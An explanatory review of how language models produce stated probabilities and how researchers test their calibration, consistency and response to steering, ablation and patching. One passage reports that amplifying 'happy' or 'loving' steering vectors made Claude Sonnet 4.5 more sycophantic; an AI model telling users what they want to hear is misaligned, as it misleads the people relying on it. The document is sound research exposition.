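# Testing the probabilities language models state: calibration, logical consistency and stability under internal interventions

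## What a language model's probability is and how it can fail

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and people often ask them how likely an answer is to be correct or how likely an event is to happen. The reply may contain a number such as "70%". Anyone who wants to act on that number needs to know how it relates to what turns out to be true. Researchers have several tests for this, and they increasingly repeat those tests after altering the model's internal workings.

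### From text to a distribution over tokens

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as their example. Given that text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits u into probabilities p:

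p_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

In Jurafsky and Martin's toy vocabulary of four words, "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The program picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Before the softmax, the program divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from .44 to .59, although the model is the same.

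The logits come from a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Attention heads in each layer bring in information from earlier tokens, and feedforward networks process the information at a single position. Neither overwrites the vector. Each component reads it, computes something and adds the result back, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. At the top, one matrix converts the final vector into logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, draw a useful consequence from this design. Since every component only adds to the stream, the logits are also a sum, with a term for each attention head, each feedforward network and the original token. (Normalization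 steps, which rescale the vector along the way, make the sum less tidy in practice.)

A stated probability, one the model writes as text, comes from the same process. The "7" in "70%" is a token selected over other digits. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes using the whole distribution over digits instead of only the digit that appears. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4, and the second is always 0. The reader sees either 90% or 70%, but the weighted average is 82%.

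### Three ways to get a number

Researchers get probabilities from a model by reading token probabilities from its output layer, by asking it for a number, or by sampling many answers and counting how often each one appears.

Token probabilities are easiest to read when the entire answer is one token, as in a multiple-choice test. In a common variant, researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Longer answers are harder because the same meaning can be worded in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that it is unclear how to turn the token probabilities of such strings into confidence in their shared meaning.

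The probability a model gives an answer also depends heavily on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and changed only the text before each answer. It scored each answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. This score averaged .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too, and the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one rose from .568 to .757. It therefore makes little sense to give an answer's token probability without also giving the prompt.

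Asking the model for a number is simpler, and it works on models whose internals outsiders can't access. Kim and Kang asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct ...". Nothing in the mechanism forces this number to agree with the token probabilities of the guess, and mostly it doesn't. In one experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of the answer explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence.

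The sampling method puts the same question to the model many times and groups the answers by meaning. If 12 of 16 replies amount to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 75%. Nakkiran and colleagues found this measure very accurate for base models, which are trained only to predict text. They suggest that training tends to correct mismatches between confidence and accuracy because doing so is an easy way to predict text better. For example, if a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could improve its predictions by making that answer a little less likely. In the same experiments, confidence no longer matched accuracy after reinforcement learning on instructions, or when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

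Counting also assumes that a model gives each answer exactly as often as it "believes" that answer, which nobody can check by inspecting the weights. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) separate a model's uncertainty about the world from the randomness of its sampling, and note that the count measures only the randomness. Counting still did best in their comparison of the three methods, which used one Qwen reasoning model and 1,500 factual questions. A correct answer outscored a wrong one 82.5% of the time under counting, 59.6% under the true-or-false method and 55.9% when the model stated a number. Stated numbers did better in Kim and Kang's study, where the equivalent figure averaged 70.2%.

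### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

A language model's stated probability can refer to its own answer or to an event in the world. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia and adds "90%", the number is the model's probability that its answer is correct. When someone asks whether a bill will become law this year and the model writes "30%", the number refers to the bill becoming law, and that event is the same whatever the model writes.

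To compare a model's confidence before and after altering it, a researcher has to hold the answer fixed. Otherwise the model may switch from Canberra to Sydney, and its new confidence will be about a different claim from the old 90%. Confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer, a complication that doesn't arise with a forecast about a bill. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when the same answer appears in the user's message.

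Counting samples is also riskier for events. Suppose a model internally puts rain tomorrow at 70% and always gives the likelier answer, which is the best policy for being right as often as possible. It will answer "yes" every time, and counting its answers will give a probability of 100%. Asking for a number is therefore usually more sensible for events, and the rules of probability provide a way to check the numbers without knowing the outcomes. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check on GPT-4, now an old model. Its probabilities for an event and for the opposite event should have added up to 1, but combinations of this kind deviated systematically from the values the rules require.

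### Log-odds

Percentages are awkward for comparing changes because a rise from 50% to 51% hardly matters, while one from 99% to 100% removes all doubt. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), spread out the extremes, with 50% at 0 and both 0% and 100% infinitely far away.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Probability after adding 1 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 2.7% |
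| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 23.2% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 73.1% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 96.1% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 99.6% |

Log-odds also correspond directly to what the model computes. When a model chooses between "True" and "False", the log-odds of "True" equal the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". A component that adds 1 to that difference therefore raises the probability of "True" by 23 percentage points if it was 50%, but by less than 1 point if it was already near 100%.

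### Four properties that can come apart

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so claims given a probability of 70% are true 70% of the time. A common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gap between the two. Discrimination is how well higher probabilities separate true cases from false ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a true case gets a higher probability than a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Logical consistency means that probabilities for related statements obey the rules of probability. Stability means that a probability stays the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the wording of the question.

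A model that outputs 50% for every question is perfectly stable and passes the negation test, since 50% for an event and 50% for its opposite add up to 100%. If half the events happen, it is also perfectly calibrated. Yet its probabilities give the user no information about which events are more likely. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) included this case in a simulation with 100,000 questions, where half of all answers were correct on average. The constant 50% got an ECE of 0.00, a perfect stability score and an AUROC of 0.50. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, was 0.25, as it always is for a constant 50%.

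A model that answers 50% to every question is well calibrated if half the events happen, but if only a fifth happen, its probabilities are 30 points too high. If three candidates compete for one seat, its probabilities for them add up to 150%, though only one can win. Calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions, so a good result on one set guarantees little about another.

In the same simulation, an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question failed in a subtler way. Its ECE of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 looked excellent, but it assigned the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues therefore pair stability with sensitivity, which measures whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does, and on which this estimator scored zero.

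A model can also be calibrated and informative but still inconsistent. Suppose we ask a model for each team's chance of winning in twenty matches that cannot end in a draw. In ten matches, it gives both teams 60%. In the other ten, it gives the home team 60% and the away team 20%, and the home team wins eight. The first ten matches produce twenty claims at 60%, and ten come true because each match has one winner. The other ten matches add ten claims at 60%, and eight come true. In total, 18 of the 30 claims at 60% come true, which is 60%, and two of the ten claims at 20% come true, which is 20%. The model would pass a calibration test, even though its probabilities for each match add up to 120% or 80% instead of 100%.

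Real models show the same separation between consistency and calibration. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, where answering the whole question requires answering its second step. A model's confidence in its answer to the whole question should therefore never exceed its confidence in the second step when it is given the answer to the first. Sampled confidence broke this rule on 31.0% of questions and stated confidence on 4.9%, but sampled confidence was much better calibrated. Stated confidence broke the rule less often largely because it was near 100% for everything, which left little room for violations. Some of the 31.0% may be noise, since each estimate came from 16 samples.

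### Changing the model from the inside

Researchers can also intervene in a model's computation while it runs. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a steering strength α, to the model's activations, so that an activation h becomes h + αv. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a common way to compute v from pairs of texts that differ in one trait, such as truthful and false answers, by averaging the difference between the activations each pair produces.

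Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by replacing its activation with an average over many inputs. In a transformer, other components can compensate for the one removed. When researchers removed the strongest of the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, weaker heads compensated with almost no loss of accuracy. An unchanged probability after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component was irrelevant.

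Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see what effect they have. A researcher could take an activation from a run where the model answers with 95% confidence and insert it into one where its confidence is normally 40%. If the model's confidence in the second run rises, the activation carries something that affects confidence.

Most interventions have aims unrelated to probability, such as making a model more polite or truthful. But all behaviors share the same residual stream and output matrix, so a vector added for politeness can also change the logits of digits. If it is added at an early layer, every later component receives the altered stream. Sawant and Krejčí report a side effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where amplifying "happy" or "loving" vectors made the model more sycophantic, that is, more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

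Ordinary training suggests that a steering vector's effect on probabilities may be hard to predict, though training changes a model much more broadly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests. Using an approximate measure of confidence, it finds that calibration got worse in five models and better in three, including a small Qwen model whose ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, however, finds that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models.

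The damage a researcher can detect after an intervention depends on the test they run. Suppose a steering vector adds 1 to the log-odds of every probability the model states. AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the answers does not change. But a model that used to give an event 90% and its opposite 10% now gives them 96.1% and 23.2%, for a total of 119.3%, and if it was calibrated before, it no longer is. A vector that pulls every probability toward 50% would instead bring such totals closer to 100%. If the pull were strong enough, the model would answer 50% to everything after rounding.

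## How a stated probability forms inside the model

When asked how sure it is of an answer it has given, a model could work out a number then, from the question and the answer, or it could retrieve a confidence signal that formed while it was answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by Dharshan Kumaran and five colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls these the just-in-time and cached retrieval hypotheses. The difference matters to anyone who alters a model and then measures its probabilities, because it determines which tokens and layers an intervention has to reach.

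The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, and trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model answered 77.4% of the questions correctly. In a second prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its earlier answer and asked it to choose, without any reasoning, one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). These ratings were fairly informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

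Most of the interventions target either the line break right after the answer or the colon that ends the prompt, where the model produces its rating. The token after the line break serves as a control. Attention in these models only runs backward, so any confidence signal at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the request for a rating, which comes later.

### Five interventions

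The researchers first built a steering vector from the 25 correct answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest, subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Since every answer was correct, the vector can't simply encode whether an answer is right. Adding it at the final colon should change the rating under either hypothesis, but adding it at the line break should work only if the model stores confidence there. Ratings rose and fell with the direction of the vector at both places, while steering the control token had no effect. The effect was strongest in layers 21–25 at the line break and in layers 30–35 at the final colon, as expected if the model stores a signal and reads it out later.

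For activation patching, they first replaced the answer's tokens with averages, so the model could no longer tell what the answer was. On questions where it had been confident, its rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at a single token and layer. If the model judges the answer only on request, restoring the line break should not help much, because the answer is still unreadable. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered almost everything, which was inevitable because the output is computed directly from that activation.

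Mean ablation tests whether the model needs the activation at the line break. Replacing that activation with an average over 100 trials partly disrupted the ratings, most of all at layer 25. Under the just-in-time hypothesis this should have been harmless, because the model would not need the line break. The same replacement at the final colon also partly disrupted the ratings, from about layer 30 onward. At the control token it again made no difference.

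The line break might hold only a summary of the answer, which the model judges later. This would be consistent with the just-in-time hypothesis. To test this, the researchers swapped line-break activations between unrelated questions of similar length. A summary from an unrelated question should cause general confusion, whatever the confidence of the trial it came from. Instead, activations from low-confidence trials lowered the ratings of high-confidence ones, and the reverse swap raised ratings. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between trials with similar confidence. A summary of the donor's question and answer together could still produce this pattern, if the model judged how well the two fit. The steering result makes that less likely, because a single vector averaged over unrelated questions was enough to move the ratings.

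The last method, attention blocking, blocks one token from taking in information from another. For this test, the researchers used a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from the control token. Blocking the colon from the line break changed about 21%, with the peak at layers 30–36. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, with the peak at layers 22–28. So the signal appears to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

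With the original prompt, however, stopping the colon from attending to the line break had no effect. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the two, and the signal probably passes through some of them. When the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the last token of the answer, 50% of ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 20% changed. The line break is therefore a major route, but some information gets through in other ways.

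Large interventions can also change a model's output simply by pushing its activations outside their normal range. The researchers therefore compared altered activations with the variation between ordinary trials, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Their table shows that the stronger steering setting gave similarities of 0.992 to 0.995, while 95% of ordinary pairs had at least 0.997, although they report that all the interventions stayed well within the natural range. The weaker setting did stay within the range and still changed the ratings. Activations at the control token also shifted about as far as those at the line break without affecting confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results.

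### How far the result extends

Most effects at the line break were partial. The paper treats cached retrieval as the main route to a rating in the settings tested, but not necessarily the only one. The trivia answers were typically only a few tokens long. The prompt wording never varied within each format, so the experiments don't show whether asking the model to sound cautious changes the stored signal or only how the model expresses it.

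The pattern held in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, although steering was weaker there. It held only partly in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. Patching and swapping at the line break worked, but mean ablation had no effect. Information about confidence was spread over the reasoning text and was strongest at its end, so the model could probably still draw on it when the line break was ablated. In reasoning models, an ablation that changes nothing is therefore especially weak evidence that the model doesn't use the ablated position.

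These experiments also cover only a model's confidence in its own answers. A model that gives a 30% chance of rain has no earlier answer to judge, so the number may form differently.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, an independent group (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied the later stage, when the model writes the number. They took wrong answers that small Qwen and Llama models had given with high confidence, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the cases where this lowered the model's confidence. They then looked for the components responsible for the difference. These were mostly feedforward networks and a few attention heads in the middle and late layers, acting at the last token of the prompt. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model eliminated 74–79% of its preference for high numbers over low ones. This agrees with the late readout in Gemma, but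 it doesn't show where the underlying signal comes from.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The Gemma researchers tested whether the stored signal was just a copy of the answer's token probabilities. They computed the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the answer tokens' log-probabilities, along with the values for the first and last token. Together, these six measures explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. (The earlier figure of 4.9% used only the mean, with the answer and rating from the same run.) When the model rated the same answers twice, one set of ratings explained only 40% of the variance in the other, so no predictor could be expected to explain all of it.

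Interventions at the last token before the answer gave similar evidence. The model computes the first token of its answer from the activation there, so if stated confidence were a readout of token probabilities, changing that activation should change the stated confidence. Steering, patching and ablation at that token did not change it.

Stated confidence therefore contains something that the token probabilities don't. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* interprets this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The variance figures can't establish that, because they come from a regression trained to predict the model's *ratings*, and a bias toward confident-sounding ratings would help such a regression as much as real knowledge would. Stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the mean log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75).

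If the extra component is a real evaluation, it should help a model catch its own mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its own trivia answers and asked whether they were correct. It confirmed 98% of the correct ones, but also 68% of the wrong ones. Among wrong answers, token probabilities gave no clue as to which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence did much better (0.74), and a probe on the line-break activations did better still, at 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the analysis. (A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations.)

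Gemma could then revise its answers. Among the wrong answers it changed, the probe predicted which replacements would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while token probabilities and stated confidence did no better than chance. This result is modest, but it concerns whether an answer is correct, whereas the other results concern the model's confidence in it.

### Whether the signal affects behavior

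A model's confidence signal may influence its behavior as well as what it says about itself. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this signal to decide when not to answer. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then were given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% on the full set.

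The token probability of the model's original choice, rescaled to match its accuracy, was the best predictor of abstention. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. GPT-4o behaved as if it had a soft threshold at 77% confidence, where it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probability did, but in all four models it still helped predict abstention after accounting for token probability.

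The researchers then steered Gemma with a vector for high or low confidence. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting, compared with about 28% without steering. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in token probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

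The steering results show that a direction in Gemma's activations controls abstention, but they are weaker evidence that this direction represents an estimate of being correct. The researchers built the steering vector by comparing trials in which the best answer beat the abstention option by a wide margin with trials in which the margin was narrow, so it may encode a preference for answering as well as confidence in the answer. The model also abstains exactly when the abstention option has the highest token probability, so shifting probability away from that option is almost the same as abstaining less.

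In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given percentage. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the threshold exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, even though the instruction called for an answer. Gemma hardly responded to the first version of the instruction, so the researchers had to reword it.

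### Commitment or correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's confidence better predicts its decision to give an answer or the answer's correctness. Models answered a question, rated their confidence and later decided, in a separate prompt, whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. For each confidence measure, Kumaran subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness from the AUROC for predicting the decision. Across eight model configurations and four question sets, the difference averaged +0.16 for stated confidence and was close to zero for token probability.

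A positive difference doesn't prove much by itself, because it can arise even when a model's confidence reflects only evidence about correctness. Suppose such a confidence estimate predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.70, and the model abstains whenever the estimate falls below 60%. Confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, so the difference is +0.30.

To get around this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for and tested what was left. He also did the reverse, removing from token probability the part that stated confidence could account for. The table gives median AUROCs across four models without step-by-step reasoning, each tested on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

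| What is left | Predicting abstention | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, with the part shared with token probability removed | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, with the part shared with stated confidence removed | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The component unique to stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer or abstain, but it predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance. Part of the link to abstention may come from the method, since the rating and the decision both require the model to judge an answer it has already given, while token probability comes from producing the answer. That would not explain why this component fails to predict correctness. The distinction between stated confidence and token probability is less certain in reasoning models, where token probability captures less of the evidence. Stated confidence predicted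 correctness better than token probability in four of the seven comparisons with those models.

Activations in Gemma 4 31B fit the same account. A probe at the token after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. A second probe there predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, about as well as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 with the part of the stated-confidence vector that was unrelated to token probability. Steering toward low confidence increased abstention, while steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained anyway.

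### Where the readings conflict

All of these studies agree that stated confidence is more than a readout of token probabilities, but they disagree about what else it reflects. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes the additional part as an evaluation of the answer's quality, while Kumaran describes it as mainly a readiness to commit to the answer. Only Kumaran tested whether the additional part predicts correctness, and it didn't on the questions used. The error-detection results of Kumaran and colleagues mostly fit either view, because a model that rejects its own answer is also declining to commit to it. The exception is the AUROC of 0.61 for successful corrections, which suggests that the stored signal contains at least a little information about correctness that isn't in the model's outputs.

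The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. On open trivia questions, Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness almost as well as its token probabilities did. On the multiple-choice questions in the commitment study, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68 for models without step-by-step reasoning, and token probability did better. The commitment reading is better supported for multiple-choice questions, but nobody has run the same analysis on the trivia questions behind the other view. Except for the work of Zhao and colleagues, all of this evidence comes from overlapping teams at Google DeepMind, and the work on internal activations relies heavily on Google's Gemma models.

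A second conflict concerns where the signal forms. In the trivia experiments, the last token before the answer had no influence on stated confidence. In the abstention experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, activations at the corresponding token explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence, and steering there changed how often Gemma abstained. Differences between the tasks could explain this. A multiple-choice question lists the options, so the model can compare them before it answers, whereas with an open question it has nothing to evaluate until it has written something. The model also produces its abstention decision at that token, while a confidence rating comes much later in the text. A token position that works for steering stated confidence in one question format may therefore not work in another.

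## Measuring calibration when answers are round, extreme or invalid

Calibration scores compare probabilities with outcomes. For each question i, let p_i be the model's probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and let y_i be 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. The same formulas apply to confidence in an answer and to forecasts of events, but the results belong in separate tables because a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

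### Four scores

To compute ECE, researchers sort the N probabilities into groups of similar values, called bins, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of claims that were true:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of probabilities in bin b, conf(b) is their average, and acc(b) is the share of the corresponding claims that are true. Suppose a model states 90% for 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and 60% for 40 answers, of which 26 are right. The first group is right 70% of the time, a gap of 0.20, and the second 65% of the time, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, the ECE doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

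The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The average in the example is 0.242, and lower is better.

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what turned out to be true:

Log score = −(1/N) Σ_i [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

Lower log loss is also better, but the penalty for confident mistakes grows much faster than with the Brier score. A wrong answer scores 2.30 at 90% confidence and 4.61 at 99%. The example's log loss is 0.720, which is worse than the 0.693 for a model with no information that always answers 50%. Its Brier score is slightly better than the 0.25 for that same model.

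AUROC uses only the ranking of the probabilities. The example has 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, which make 2,176 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher probability in 588 pairs and the lower one in 468, and 1,120 pairs are tied. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance. AUROC shows how much relabeling the model's numbers could help, which the other scores don't show directly. Replacing every 90% with 70% and every 60% with 65% removes the calibration error, but the probabilities still barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

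| Probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.14 | 0.242 | 0.720 | 0.53 |
| Relabeled as 70% and 65% | 0 | 0.217 | 0.625 | 0.53 |
| 68% for every answer | 0 | 0.218 | 0.627 | 0.50 |

### Why a low ECE proves little

The last row of the table shows a model that ignores the questions and always states its overall accuracy, *a*. All its answers fall into one bin, so its ECE is |*a* − *a*| = 0. A fraction *a* of its answers are right, each with a squared error of (1 − *a*)², and the other 1 − *a* are wrong, each with a squared error of *a*². Its Brier score is therefore *a*(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *a*)*a*² = *a*(1 − *a*). *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the constant forecast as a way to game ECE.

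The formula a(1 − a) is also a useful benchmark for the Brier score, because it is the score from always forecasting the accuracy a. A Brier score of 0.05 is slightly worse than this benchmark on questions with 95% accuracy, where the benchmark is 0.0475, but far better on questions with 50% accuracy, where it is 0.25.

The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. ECE lacks this property. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states each one exactly never uses the same number twice. Without binning, ECE then compares each stated probability with the outcome of a single event, which is 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 50%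 gets an ECE near zero, given enough events.

Binning makes this example less extreme, but Hartline and colleagues show that a constant forecast does at least as well as a varied one with the same average on every calibration measure that existed before theirs. Their alternative splits the probabilities at a cutoff, totals p − y on each side, adds the squares of the two totals and divides by N². It then averages the result over all possible cutoffs. With 60 answers at 90% and 40 at 60%, a cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9 gives totals of 12 and −2, and a result of 0.0148. Any other cutoff puts all the answers on one side, with a total of 10 and a result of 0.01. The average is 0.0114. On this measure, no forecast has a lower expected error than the true probabilities. However, answering 68% every time would still get zero in this sample, so the measure can complement the Brier score but not replace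 it.

The choice of score can change which method looks best. *JUCAL* (2026) compared ways of calibrating groups of text and image classifiers, and one method came second overall but was among the worst on ECE.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that ECE also depends on the number of questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model has some ECE, because observed frequencies vary by chance. With 100 answers at 70%, the observed frequency typically differs from 70% by about 4 percentage points, and with 1,000 answers by about 1. A researcher who tests a model on 1,000 questions before an intervention and 100 afterwards will therefore tend to measure a higher ECE afterwards, even if the model's calibration hasn't changed.

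### What round numbers do to the scores

Language models use very little of the percentage scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on knowledge, math and common-misconception questions and asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

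The clustering is already present in the token probabilities. Dai and Wang looked at the most likely tokens at the point where two open models write their confidence. Multiples of five accounted for 92.4% of these tokens' total probability in Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B.

Round answers make ECE sensitive to the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, the boundaries fall exactly on the multiples of ten, so whether answers of 90% share a bin with those of 85% or 95% depends on a coding convention. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 40 answers at 80%, of which 36 are right, and 40 at 85%, of which 30 are right. If both values share a bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 82.5%, and the ECE is 0. If each has its own bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in both bins, and the ECE is 0.10.

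On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. The answers were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the binning. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which tiny changes to a model's probabilities raise its ECE from 0 to almost 0.5. If half of all events happen and a model gives each one 50%, its ECE is 0. If it instead gives 49.99% to those that happen and 50.01% to those that don't, the ECE is close to 0.5 with an even number of bins, because a boundary falls between the two values, but still 0 with an odd number, because both values fall in the same bin.

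A simple way to handle round answers is to give each stated value its own group, as in the first worked example. Values that occur only a few times still need merging, preferably by a rule the researcher chose before seeing the results.

Ties cause a similar problem for scores that use rankings. More than half the pairs in the worked example are tied. Its AUROC is 0.53 if each tie counts as half a success, but it would be 0.27 if ties counted as failures and 0.78 if they counted as successes.

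*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* shows the effect on a related score, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. This curve plots how accurate the remaining answers are after a user discards the least confident ones. When many answers have the same confidence, the user must keep or discard them together, so the curve should move in steps. Much of the available software draws straight lines between the steps instead, which inflates the score. The method that samples four answers and counts them ranked first of five with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683).

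### Getting finer numbers

One option is to use a scale from 0 to 20, which cut the share of probability on multiples of five to 67.3% in Llama 4 Maverick and 69.8% in Qwen3-235B. Multiples of five make up a little over a fifth of the options on either scale, so rarity doesn't explain the drop. Each step on the shorter scale is worth 5 percentage points, so little of the detail that the models were using is lost. ECE fell in all six models, for instance from 0.08 to 0.05 in GPT-5.2 and from 0.17 to 0.15 in the small Qwen3-30B.

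Other scales made the results worse. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the models kept answering near the top of the scale, and GPT-5.2's ECE doubled to 0.16. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of replies were well outside the range.

The case for a 0–20 scale is weaker for events, because the scale has no value between 0% and 5%, which matters for a rare event such as a bank failure. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) also tried smaller scales, on problems where Bayes' rule gives the right probability. Models repeated percentages from the question less often, but their errors grew.

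A second option is to keep the usual scale and use the digit averaging from *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations*:

Confidence = Σ_d 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose the model writes "95%". The calculation then has three steps:

1. Read the probabilities of the tens digit. If 9 has probability 0.7 and 8 has 0.3, the contribution is 90 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.3 = 87.
2. Read the probabilities of the units digit that follows the 9. If 5 has probability 0.8 and 0 has 0.2, the contribution is 5 × 0.8 = 4.
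3. Add the two, which gives 91%.

This average is approximate, because the units digit might have had different probabilities after an 8. If 5 and 0 were equally likely after an 8, the exact average would be 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 82.5 = 90.6%. Computing the exact average requires running the model again for each possible tens digit, which most commercial interfaces don't allow. The method also assumes that every digit is its own token and that the number has two digits. "100" starts with a 1 and "5" has no tens digit, so a program will badly misread such answers unless it handles them separately.

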